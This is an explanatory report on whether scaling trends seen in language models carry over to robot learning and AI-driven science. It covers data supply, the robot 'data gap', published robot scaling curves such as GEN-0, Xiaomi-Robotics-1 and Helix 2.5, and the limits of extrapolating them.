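# What Scaling Trends Outside Language Imply for Forecasts of Physical Automation and AI-Driven Science

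## What is being forecast, and what counts as scaling evidence?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved unusually predictably with scale. When developers train them with more text, parameters and computing power, their prediction errors fall by amounts that researchers can estimate in advance from smaller experiments. Forecasters now ask whether robots, and AI models of proteins, materials and laboratory experiments, will improve as predictably, and when that would automate physical labour or speed up scientific discovery. These forecasts are harder to make than those for language, because robot data are scarcer than text and physical results take longer to check. The forecast date also depends on what exactly is being predicted. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can still give dates decades apart if one is predicting a laboratory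 demonstration and the other an economy run by machines.

### Training, loss and compute

The AI models discussed here are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes training as feeding the model an input, comparing its output with the correct one, and changing the parameters to reduce the difference. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is whatever comes next, so one passage yields many training examples. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Researchers usually report it for data they kept out of training, since a large model can do well on its training data by memorising it.

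Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For most language models, a rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters, the number of training examples, and the number of passes over the data. This rule comes from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its widely used database of AI models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by this rule. Epoch AI also counts the compute used to train any pretrained model that developers build on. This matters for robots because many robot systems start from a model that somebody else trained on images and text.

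Such a starting point is often a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's error and its data, size or training compute, which researchers use to predict larger models. For data alone, a common form is:

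L(D) = E + A / D^b

Here L(D) is the loss after training on an amount of data D, counted in tokens, demonstrations or hours. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The constant A sets the size of the reducible part, which is the loss above E, and the exponent b sets how quickly that part shrinks as D grows. The reducible part follows a power law, so each doubling of D shrinks it by the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues added a similar term for model size and interpreted E, for language, as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even an ideal model could not remove.

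The smaller the exponent, the more data it takes to reduce the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of Hoffmann's charts, and obtained a floor of 1.82, a data constant of about 2,085 and a data exponent of 0.37. If model size is no constraint, the loss is 0.46 above its floor with ten billion tokens, 0.20 above with a hundred billion, and about 0.09 above with a trillion. The first 90 billion added tokens lower the loss by 0.26, and the next 900 billion lower it by 0.11. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes between six and seven times as much data at this exponent, and would take about a thousand times as much if the exponent were 0.1.

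Fitted exponents can be unreliable. Hoffmann's team had obtained 0.285 for the same exponent, at which a halving takes about eleven times the data, and Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to fitting software that stopped too early. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for a family of open language models named Pythia, leaving the floor E out of the fit changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Any weakness in the fit carries over into a forecast that extends the curve far beyond its last measured point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.

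Benchmark scores often follow a different pattern, a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in the input changes the score by the same amount, for example from 50% to 60% and then to 70%. The trend must flatten before it reaches 100%, so it can describe only part of the progress on a benchmark.

### How robots learn, and from what

A robot's policy is the program or network that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many developers now obtain policies by imitation, also called behavioural cloning. A person performs a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the movements that follow. Training then adjusts the network's parameters so that it better predicts the recorded movements from the images and joint positions that preceded them. Most of the scaling evidence concerns manipulation, which means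 grasping, moving, inserting, folding or assembling objects. A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text, in the hope that knowledge of objects and instructions will carry over to movement.

The recordings come from several sources:

- Teleoperation data are recordings of a robot's movements while a person controls it. They match the machine exactly, but every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator, and the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching.
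- Robot-free demonstration data come from people who do the task with handheld grippers or wearable sensors. A handheld gripper costs a few hundred dollars. It leaves the robot's arm out of the record, so developers still have to check that the arm can make the same movement.
- Egocentric video comes from a camera worn by the person doing the task. It is the cheapest of the physical recordings, but it contains neither motor commands nor forces, and human hands differ from robot grippers.
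- Simulation produces robot movements in software at almost no cost per attempt. Its value depends on how well the simulated physics matches the real thing, which is hardest where objects touch, slip or bend.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, concludes that cheaper sources of physical recordings generally provide data that match the working robot less closely. This complicates the use of D, the amount of data, in scaling laws, which usually treat every unit of data as equally informative and count only compute as an input. Successive robot recordings closely resemble one another, so a large dataset can behave like a small one repeated many times. Training compute also excludes the hours operators spend collecting data and resetting the scene. Developers want all these sources to produce transfer, meaning success on objects, places, tasks or robots that were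 not in the training data.

### World models and scientific models

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene, often given an action. *Physical AI* uses a closed drawer to show why this is hard. The drawer may be unlocked or latched and looks the same either way, but a pull opens it only if it is unlocked. A useful world model has to allow for both possibilities until a pull shows which is true. A video generator may not be able to do this. It can produce a convincing video of a person opening a drawer without being able to predict how the effects of a robot's push and pull would differ.

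A specialised scientific model is trained on one kind of scientific data, such as protein structures or crystals. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AI-driven science can also use a language-model agent, which is a general-purpose language model that plans, uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Either can propose experiments for a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice.

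### The targets of a forecast

Phrases such as "general-purpose robots" and "AI-driven discovery" cover several different events, which may lie many years apart.

| Target | What has happened when it is met |
|---|---|
| **Robots** | |
| A task done in a laboratory | A robot completes a chosen task in a stated share of attempts, under conditions that its developers control |
| Reliable work in new places | A robot does useful work for whole shifts, in homes or workplaces absent from its training data, with little human help |
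| Mass deployment | Customers run such robots in large numbers because they cost less, or do better, than the alternatives |
| Most physical labour automated | Machines do most of the physical work that people do today |
| **Science** | |
| A benchmark score | A model's predictions match known answers that its developers withheld from training |
| A validated result | An experiment confirms a prediction whose truth nobody knew beforehand |
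| A drug or material in use | Doctors prescribe the drug, or manufacturers build with the material |

The last robot target defines the physical automation lag, the time between the automation of most cognitive work and the automation of most physical work, which some forecasters try to estimate. A date for any earlier row gives at best a lower bound on that lag. The science rows also differ in how results are checked. A computer can score a benchmark in minutes, validating a result takes laboratory work, and a new drug has to pass human trials that usually last years.

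### From lower loss to economic effect

A scaling curve usually measures a quantity in the top row of either half of the table, or one that comes before it. To forecast the later rows, a forecaster has to argue that lower loss leads to a higher success rate, that a higher success rate leads to reliability, that customers will buy reliable machines, and that widespread use of those machines will change output or the pace of discovery. Each of these is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

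Even for language models, lower loss does not always bring predictable gains on specific tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend. Measuring loss on different text could even reverse which training data appeared better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more encouraging work, in which loss corresponded to capability across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stayed the same. That condition is hard to meet in robotics, where developers often seek gains by adding new kinds of data.

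The best direct test on a robot is a small study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026). Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a single task, in which a low-cost arm picks up a green ball and drops it in a basket, and compared their errors on held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 attempts on the real arm. Within each type, more demonstrations brought lower error and more success. Across types the ranking was reversed, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In nearly all the others the arm never moved. The training recordings began with a pause before the operator's first movement, so staying still was correct on those frames, and no recording showed an arm that failed to start. After Cowling cut out the pauses, matched versions of the policy went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34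 in 70, an improvement that was not reflected in the error figures. Some of the reversal is an artefact of scoring the policies over movements of different lengths. But two policies scored over the same length had almost equal errors at 200 demonstrations and succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts.

Researchers can fit a curve to success rates instead of loss. Sartor and Thompson (2024) did this in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* with the scaling studies they found among 327 papers, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) does it for three simulated tasks. On real robots this is slow and laborious, because every attempt takes minutes and somebody has to put the objects back. Many of the studies Sartor and Thompson found contain only two or three data points. Three points are just enough to determine A, b and E, which leaves none to test the curve.

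Reliability is much harder to achieve than success on a short task. *Physical AI* shows that if a job has fifty independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time. If the robot detects nine in ten of its failures and repairs eight in ten of those it detects, the figure rises to about 76%. Short demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and it takes roughly 300 in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

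Sartor and Thompson note that industrial and home uses often demand success rates above 99%, where a small exponent adds most to the data required. With an exponent of 0.25, close to the average they found for robot data, and a failure-rate floor of zero, cutting failures from 10% to 1% takes ten thousand times as much data. With a floor of 2%, no amount of the same kind of data would cut failures to 1%. Better sensors, a different training method or a more varied dataset might lower the floor, but the original curve can't predict when those improvements will arrive.

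*Physical AI* proposes judging a robot by its cost per valid output, which includes equipment, operation, human assistance, maintenance and spoiled material. By that measure, a new policy that succeeds more often can still be worse if its recoveries take longer or need more staff. Robots of the same model also differ in camera position and wear, so a policy that works on one may fail on another. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), published scaling curves mostly describe how policies improve with resources before deployment, or how a single attempt improves with more computation, and do not directly describe a working robot that keeps turning experience into new skills. Forecasts based on these curves could therefore be too low or too high, since robots at work might generate the data that laboratories lack or might mostly repeat what they already do well.

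The economic effect depends on the work that remains. If physical tasks take up half the labour hours in a business and robots do all of them at no cost, output per hour of human labour can at most double until something else changes. The same limit applies to discovery. If a drug programme spends one year choosing a molecule and nine years testing it, a perfect model of molecules that replaced only the choosing would save one year in ten. The model could save more time if it picked molecules that fail less often in patients, but a better score on known molecules would not establish that it does.

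## Was language an unusually data-rich domain?

Developers could keep extending the scaling curves for language because there was always more text to train on. According to Potter, GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, was trained on about 300 billion tokens scraped from the internet, and the largest models now use tens of trillions. People had already written this text for other reasons, on almost every subject, and developers could copy it for almost nothing. It also needed no labelling, because models learn by predicting the next token, which is already in the text. Robotics had no comparable supply of existing data. Jang, in *World models for robotics*, contrasts the writing of billions of people across history with robotics, where researchers celebrate when a laboratory collects thousands of hours of teleoperation.

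### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the about 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, those pages hold a little over 400 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

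Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. Training on the same text several times also improves models, and they treated this as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Epoch AI puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That total counts good text more than once, and without the repeats, 10% to 40% of the median unadjusted stock is only 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens.

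The effective stock of text is about a thousand times what GPT-3 used, so developers could enlarge their training sets for years before supply limited them. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock grows by at most 10% a year, while training sets for language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If those trends continued, developers would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032.

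### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known comparison with robots comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. His *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), measures text by the time a person would need to read it and robot data by the time operators spent controlling the robots. Goldberg credits the idea to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models.

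Goldberg explained the arithmetic in two later interviews. The assumed reading speed, in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), is 238 words a minute. In Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), the text is the training data of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, which would take about 1.2 billion hours to read. The robot data are the 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence had collected, which Goldberg rounds to one year:

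1.2 billion hours ÷ 10,000 hours per year = 120,000 years

At 238 words a minute, 1.2 billion hours of reading covers about 17 trillion words, or 21 trillion tokens at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token. That is a plausible size for a recent training set.

The 120,000 figure is a ratio between the sizes of two datasets. It equals a waiting time in years only if the world's robots keep producing one year of data per year. Goldberg admitted to The Investor's Podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point". Collection soon sped up. Three months after the editorial, the start-up Generalist AI released a model that, according to the investment firm Activant Capital, had trained on more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That dataset alone cuts the ratio to about 4,400.

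The choice of unit matters even more. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) used the same method with a smaller body of text and a faster reader, and got 20,000 years. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who preferred to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, and put the gap at one to two orders of magnitude. The same shortage can look 100,000-fold or tenfold because there is no natural way to convert hours of reading into hours of robot operation.

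Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs about as much data as a language model. Goldberg suspects that it needs far more, and says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that training robots is much more complex. But *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model trains on, and notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. The data requirement therefore depends on the learning method as well as the task.

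### Text beside six other kinds of data

Video was a larger stock of data than text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice the raw text in Google's index. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone would take about 35,000 years to watch.

Robot data are growing fast from a tiny base. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the largest datasets in robot research held a few tens of hours in about 2023, when 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours as Open X-Embodiment. The largest open dataset now has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. New data are expensive to collect. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* puts the cost of a teleoperation station at $40,000 to $60,000, compared with about $600 in parts for a wearable rig that records a person's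 movements. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a vendor's guide, estimates that a typical operator costs $36 to $40 an hour, including benefits and equipment.

Ettinger and colleagues released more than 570 hours of driving recordings in 2021 as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and robotaxi companies hold far more privately. In their AlphaFold paper that year, Jumper and colleagues counted about 100,000 proteins with experimentally solved structures, against billions of known sequences. Measurements of materials are scarcer still. Matbench, a set of benchmarks from Dunn and colleagues in 2020, includes the measured strengths of 312 steels and 4,604 measurements of band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity.

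| Data | Stock | Growth | Actions or outcomes recorded? | Cost of a new example | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 300 trillion usable tokens | 0–10% a year | Yes: the next word is the output | Almost nothing to copy | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Web video | Equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens | Rapid | Visible results, but no motor commands or forces | Almost nothing to copy | Villalobos and colleagues |
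| Robot manipulation | Over 270,000 hours in one private dataset; 3,500 in the largest open one | From about 2,000 hours in the largest pooled dataset of 2023 | Yes: movements, and often success or failure | $36–40 per operator hour, plus equipment | Activant Capital; Understanding AI; Davison; Robotics Center |
| Driving logs | Over 570 hours in one open dataset; far more in private hands | Rises with every trip a fleet makes | Yes: the paths of the car and of other road users | A trip in a car with sensors, which a fare may pay for | Ettinger and colleagues |
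| Protein sequences | Billions | Rapid | No: the sequence without its shape | Low, through DNA sequencing | Jumper and colleagues |
| Solved protein structures | About 100,000 proteins in 2021 | Slow | Yes: the shape is the answer | Months to years of laboratory work | Jumper and colleagues |
| Measured material properties | 312 steel strengths and 4,604 band gaps in one benchmark | Slow | Yes: the measured value | Making and testing a sample | Dunn and colleagues |

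Language was unusually data-rich in the sense that text is the only row in the table that combines a huge and varied stock, a recorded output and a negligible cost. It is less clear whether the other fields must wait for something similar, because several AI systems have succeeded without it.

### More data, or more varied data?

Raw volume overstates how much a model can learn when successive camera frames are so alike. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* therefore counts only one useful token per frame, although a single image takes up hundreds of tokens. The same article notes that over four million industrial robots were working in factories in 2023. They could have produced far more hours of data than any teleoperation project, but most repeat one job in one place, and Goldberg says companies save little of the data.

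The same is true of text, on a smaller scale. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filtered a web dataset to a fifth of its size and then discarded half of what was left. The model trained on the remaining tenth did better than one trained on the whole fifth.

Robots at Goldberg's own company, Ambi, have recorded about 200,000 hours, or 22 years, of parcel sorting, which is twenty times the teleoperation dataset in the editorial. Goldberg told Automated that a model trained on 1% of those recordings picked parcels more accurately than the company's previous method. But the recordings cover only parcel sorting, and the abstract of a Goldberg talk, in MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar*, says only that they close the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

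More varied training data seems to help robots where simply adding more data does not. Davison reports that a robot with no Coke can in its own training data picked one up after also being trained on data from other robots that had handled them. This is an anecdote from one of the project's organisers, but it bears on transfer, which Epoch AI identifies as the main bottleneck in making robots useful beyond narrow jobs.

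### Learning from few examples, or from none

AlphaFold is the clearest case of success with few solved examples. It predicts many protein structures with near-experimental accuracy, although Jumper and colleagues had only about 100,000 solved proteins to draw on. Sequence data made up much of the shortfall. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so comparing related sequences gives strong clues to their shape even when none of their structures has been solved. AlphaFold therefore did need big data, but most of it was sequences without known structures.

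Programs could learn to play games without human examples. Understanding AI recounts that nearly a decade ago, Google DeepMind trained a program to beat the best human Go players entirely through games against itself. The rules of Go fit in a few lines of code, and a computer can tell who has won, so the program could generate and grade its own training data using only computing power.

Language models have since moved some way in this direction. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1 that describes a version trained this way on problems whose answers software could check, with no worked solutions from people. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the underlying model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.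 Reinforcement learning made better use of what the model had learned from text, but did not make the text unnecessary.

Some robot tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Ambi's newer machine stacks boxes on pallets, and the company trained it by trial and error in simulation, where software can calculate the wasted space exactly. Goldberg says that it leaves 30% less empty space than a competing system. Driving a nail is harder to learn this way, because a robot that starts with random movements may never hit the nail and earn a reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 simulation experiment in which rewarding only success failed. Detailed intermediate rewards brought success after 50 hours of training, and 25 human demonstrations cut that to about six hours. As with R1, examples got the learner to the point where it could improve by having its results checked.

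### "Data will solve robotics"

At the largest annual robotics conference, held in Atlanta in May 2025, six researchers debated how far data can advance the field. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, alongside an editorial by Goldberg. The organisers assigned the sides, and Grassmann (2025) notes in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that all six researchers hold more mixed views in private.

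Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for data. Rus said that equations of motion work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can write such equations for folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake cited a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, as the demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, which engineers had previously had to program by hand. Garg thought that robotics would need a long empirical phase before it could produce good theory.

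Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park spoke against. Billard argued that a robot learns only from data that differ from what it already has, so scaling up wastes most of the effort. Park objected to the cost of collecting data, and added that a robot that handles more than 99 per cent of cases could still fail catastrophically in one of the rest. Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, and asked how much of each a robot needs.

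By Wang's account, most of the audience leaned towards "false". That reflects the mood of people who have to make robots work, but it is weak evidence about the motion, which never specified a date or an amount of data. Goldberg, who moderated, expects learning from data to win eventually, but recommends conventional engineering in the meantime to get robots into paid work where they can collect more. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* also predicts that data will win, and credits the recent surge in robot learning to cheap equipment that lets many people collect varied recordings. Both sides would use data, but they disagreed about how much engineers should build in beforehand, which changes how much data a robot needs. A forecast that fixes the requirement at the size of a text corpus therefore assumes an answer to that disagreement.

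### Which property mattered most

YouTube has an enormous volume and variety of video but no recorded actions. Karl Pertsch, an organiser of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that human data alone are "not a silver bullet" because robots still need examples of fine control. Ambi's set of warehouse recordings is much smaller and covers a single line of work, but it pairs what the machine saw with what it did and what happened, and it improves a product that customers already pay for.

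Recorded actions therefore look like text's most important advantage, since volume and variety do little for a policy trained without examples of what to do. Variety comes next, because it largely determines whether the policy works in new settings. Automatic checking can replace recorded actions where a computer can both run the task and grade it, as in Go, but most household and factory jobs do not yet meet that condition. The 100,000-year figure measures volume, which matters least by itself. Ten thousand hours from a thousand different kitchens could do more for a household robot than a million hours from one warehouse.

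## What do the scaling curves measured on robots show?

Robot scaling curves were few and small until late 2025. Only 13% of the papers that Sartor and Thompson reviewed contained any kind of scaling study, and only one varied training compute. From these studies, they concluded that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the robot fits use success rates and include a floor, while the language exponents listed beside them, such as 0.076 for data, come from early OpenAI work that fitted loss without a floor. When Besiroglu and colleagues included a floor, they obtained 0.37 for language, which is higher than the robot average of about 0.25.

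Companies have since published curves from much larger datasets. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) presented results from 270,000 hours of manipulation data, and the company was then adding 10,000 hours a week. *EgoScale* (2026), by Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA, measured a curve for egocentric video. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics maker Xiaomi, described a model trained mainly with handheld grippers. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, announced Helix 2.5 in September 2026. PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, describes it in detail in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), as does the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

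| Model | Data varied | Parameters | Prediction error | Test on real robots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Subsets of 270,000 hours | 1, 6 and 7 billion | Power law, on 16 sets of tasks | Blind comparisons, with no trial count | Generalist |
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of egocentric video | One size | Log-linear, on five data sizes | Five tasks, with about 20 attempts at each for every data size | Zheng and colleagues |
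| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2,500 to 20,000 hours from handheld grippers | 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion | Falls with each doubling of data | Four household tasks in new places | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Helix 2.5 | An eightfold range of recordings of people | One size | Falls smoothly over four data sizes | Three chores in 30 homes, with 420 attempts per policy | PyTorchKR; 华尔街见闻 |

### Prediction error falls smoothly

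All four developers measured how closely a model predicts recorded movements that they kept out of training. Generalist fitted the error to a power law of the form:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D_c and α are constants, and D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data. In the formula, error approaches zero as D grows, but some error must remain because people perform the same task in different ways.

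Zheng and colleagues found a log-linear trend instead:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The line accounts for 99.8% of the variation among Zheng and colleagues' five points (R² = 0.998). They define D as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and the line would reach zero at about three million hours. The trend has to flatten before that point, and they do not extend it beyond their data.

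According to 华尔街见闻, Figure tested its scaling curve by training models on nested subsets of its data and using the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest before training it. The prediction missed by 0.54% of the total fall in error across the eightfold range of data. This is good evidence that the curve is regular, but the prediction extended only one doubling beyond the data used to make it. A forecast that depends on a thousand times more data requires the curve to hold for about ten doublings.

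The model also has to be large enough to use the data. Generalist's one-billion-parameter model stopped improving during training, while its two larger models kept improving. *The Curse of Precision* reports a similar result in a simulated ball-rolling task. Success followed no clear trend (an R² of 0.22) until the researchers enlarged the network, and then the fit was almost perfect. At Xiaomi's scale, adding data helped more than enlarging the model. Xiaomi's researchers concluded that data were the main bottleneck, whereas Generalist had declared eight months earlier that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

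The ranking of datasets can depend on how developers measure error. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets on prediction error and on a second measure, which penalises movements unlike any that the demonstrators made. A combination of two datasets from one supplier had a higher prediction error than either dataset alone but did better on the second measure.

### Success on real robots also rises

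*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* has the clearest curve for task success. Researchers pretrained versions of the 5.1-billion-parameter model on different amounts of gripper data, gave each the same further training on robot data, and tested them on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The training data included these tasks, but not the rooms or the particular objects. The robot succeeded in 26% of attempts without gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000.

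In Xiaomi's measurements, each doubling of training data between 2,500 and 20,000 hours removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. Assuming the failure rate can approach zero with enough data, that corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.3, close to the average that Sartor and Thompson found in much smaller studies. The earlier trend has therefore continued at much larger dataset sizes without becoming noticeably steeper. Xiaomi trained its final model on over 100,000 hours but, to save compute, measured the curve only up to 20,000.

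In EgoScale, the average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The five tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. A robot that only picked up the tongs would score 0.4 on the fruit task. Lower prediction error went with higher scores, as it did within each type of policy in Cowling's experiment. EgoScale changed only the amount of data, so it does not show that prediction error can rank different designs.

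GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026, has the highest success rates but is the hardest to read as a scaling result. Its pretraining data had grown to over 500,000 hours, all from people wearing recording devices, and it needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Average success was 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the three tasks for which Generalist gives all three figures:

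| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The dataset had roughly doubled since GEN-0. At Xiaomi's exponent, a doubling would cut a 36% failure rate to about 29%, but the rate fell to 1%. Most of the improvement probably came from the other changes Generalist lists, including more compute, better pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The improvement is encouraging for robotics, but a forecaster can't attribute the whole jump from 64% to 99% success to more data.

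Generalist also showed long runs without human help, including 1,800 blocks packed in a row, over 200 boxes folded and 86 T-shirts folded. Unless the company picked out its best run, 1,800 successes in a row put the failure rate on this simple task below about 0.2% at 95% confidence. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried do not reach a 99% success rate, and that some uses would need a higher one.

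Helix 2.5 had a more varied test. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and compared two policies for each of three chores. One started from random parameters and the other from pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people. Everything else was the same, including the training data for each chore. An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole job within a time limit, and any safety intervention made it a failure. PyTorchKR copied the counts from Figure's chart:

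| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the starting rate as 9%. The company calls the result "zero-shot" because it collected no data in the 30 homes and trained on none of the test objects. It did train a separate policy for each chore on data from other places. The comparison is strong evidence that pretraining helps, but it has only two data points. Figure's eightfold curve measures prediction error, so it doesn't show how much each doubling of Index raises the success rate.

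### Precision and the wrong kinds of variety

Tasks that need precision are much harder to improve with data. *The Curse of Precision* reports over 100 training runs in simulation, with success measured at different tolerances. When a robot had to insert a peg with 10 millimetres of clearance, the exponent for failures was 0.72, so halving them took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 millimetres the exponent fell to 0.19, and halving failures took nearly 40 times as many. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed this relation:

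log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the tightest clearance the system can learn. As P approaches c, the data requirement grows without limit. For the peg task, c was 2.35 millimetres. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85, and cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. These results come from one learning method in simulation, so we can't assume the exact exponents hold in a factory. But they suggest that a curve measured on tidying a sofa is a poor guide to assembling electronics.

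Variety also has mixed effects. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three equal-sized pretraining samples drawn from over a million recordings by the robot maker AgiBot. After further training on four test tasks, the model pretrained on a tenth of the scenes scored 0.33, the one pretrained on the tasks most relevant to the test scored 0.36, and the one pretrained on a sample spread across all tasks and scenes scored 0.46.

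Other kinds of variety did not help. Shi and colleagues found that a model pretrained on a single type of robot adapted to other robots at least as well as one pretrained on the pooled Open X-Embodiment data. Variety among the human demonstrators made learning harder because they performed the same movement at different speeds. Correcting for speed improved performance by 15%, about as much as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

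A scaling curve fitted to total hours of data would miss two effects of mixing human and robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that recordings of people helped only once the robot pretraining data were large and varied enough. A smaller experiment would have wrongly suggested that human recordings were useless. Pei's survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a project in which a five-to-one ratio of human to robot data worked less well than a two-to-one ratio.

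### Does Helix 2.5 generalise?

Two competitors publicly criticised Figure's result (新浪科技, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026). Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that Helix 2.5 fails nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that generalisation means a robot works every time it is put in a new place, so the 44% failure rate proves that Figure's imitation learning does not generalise.

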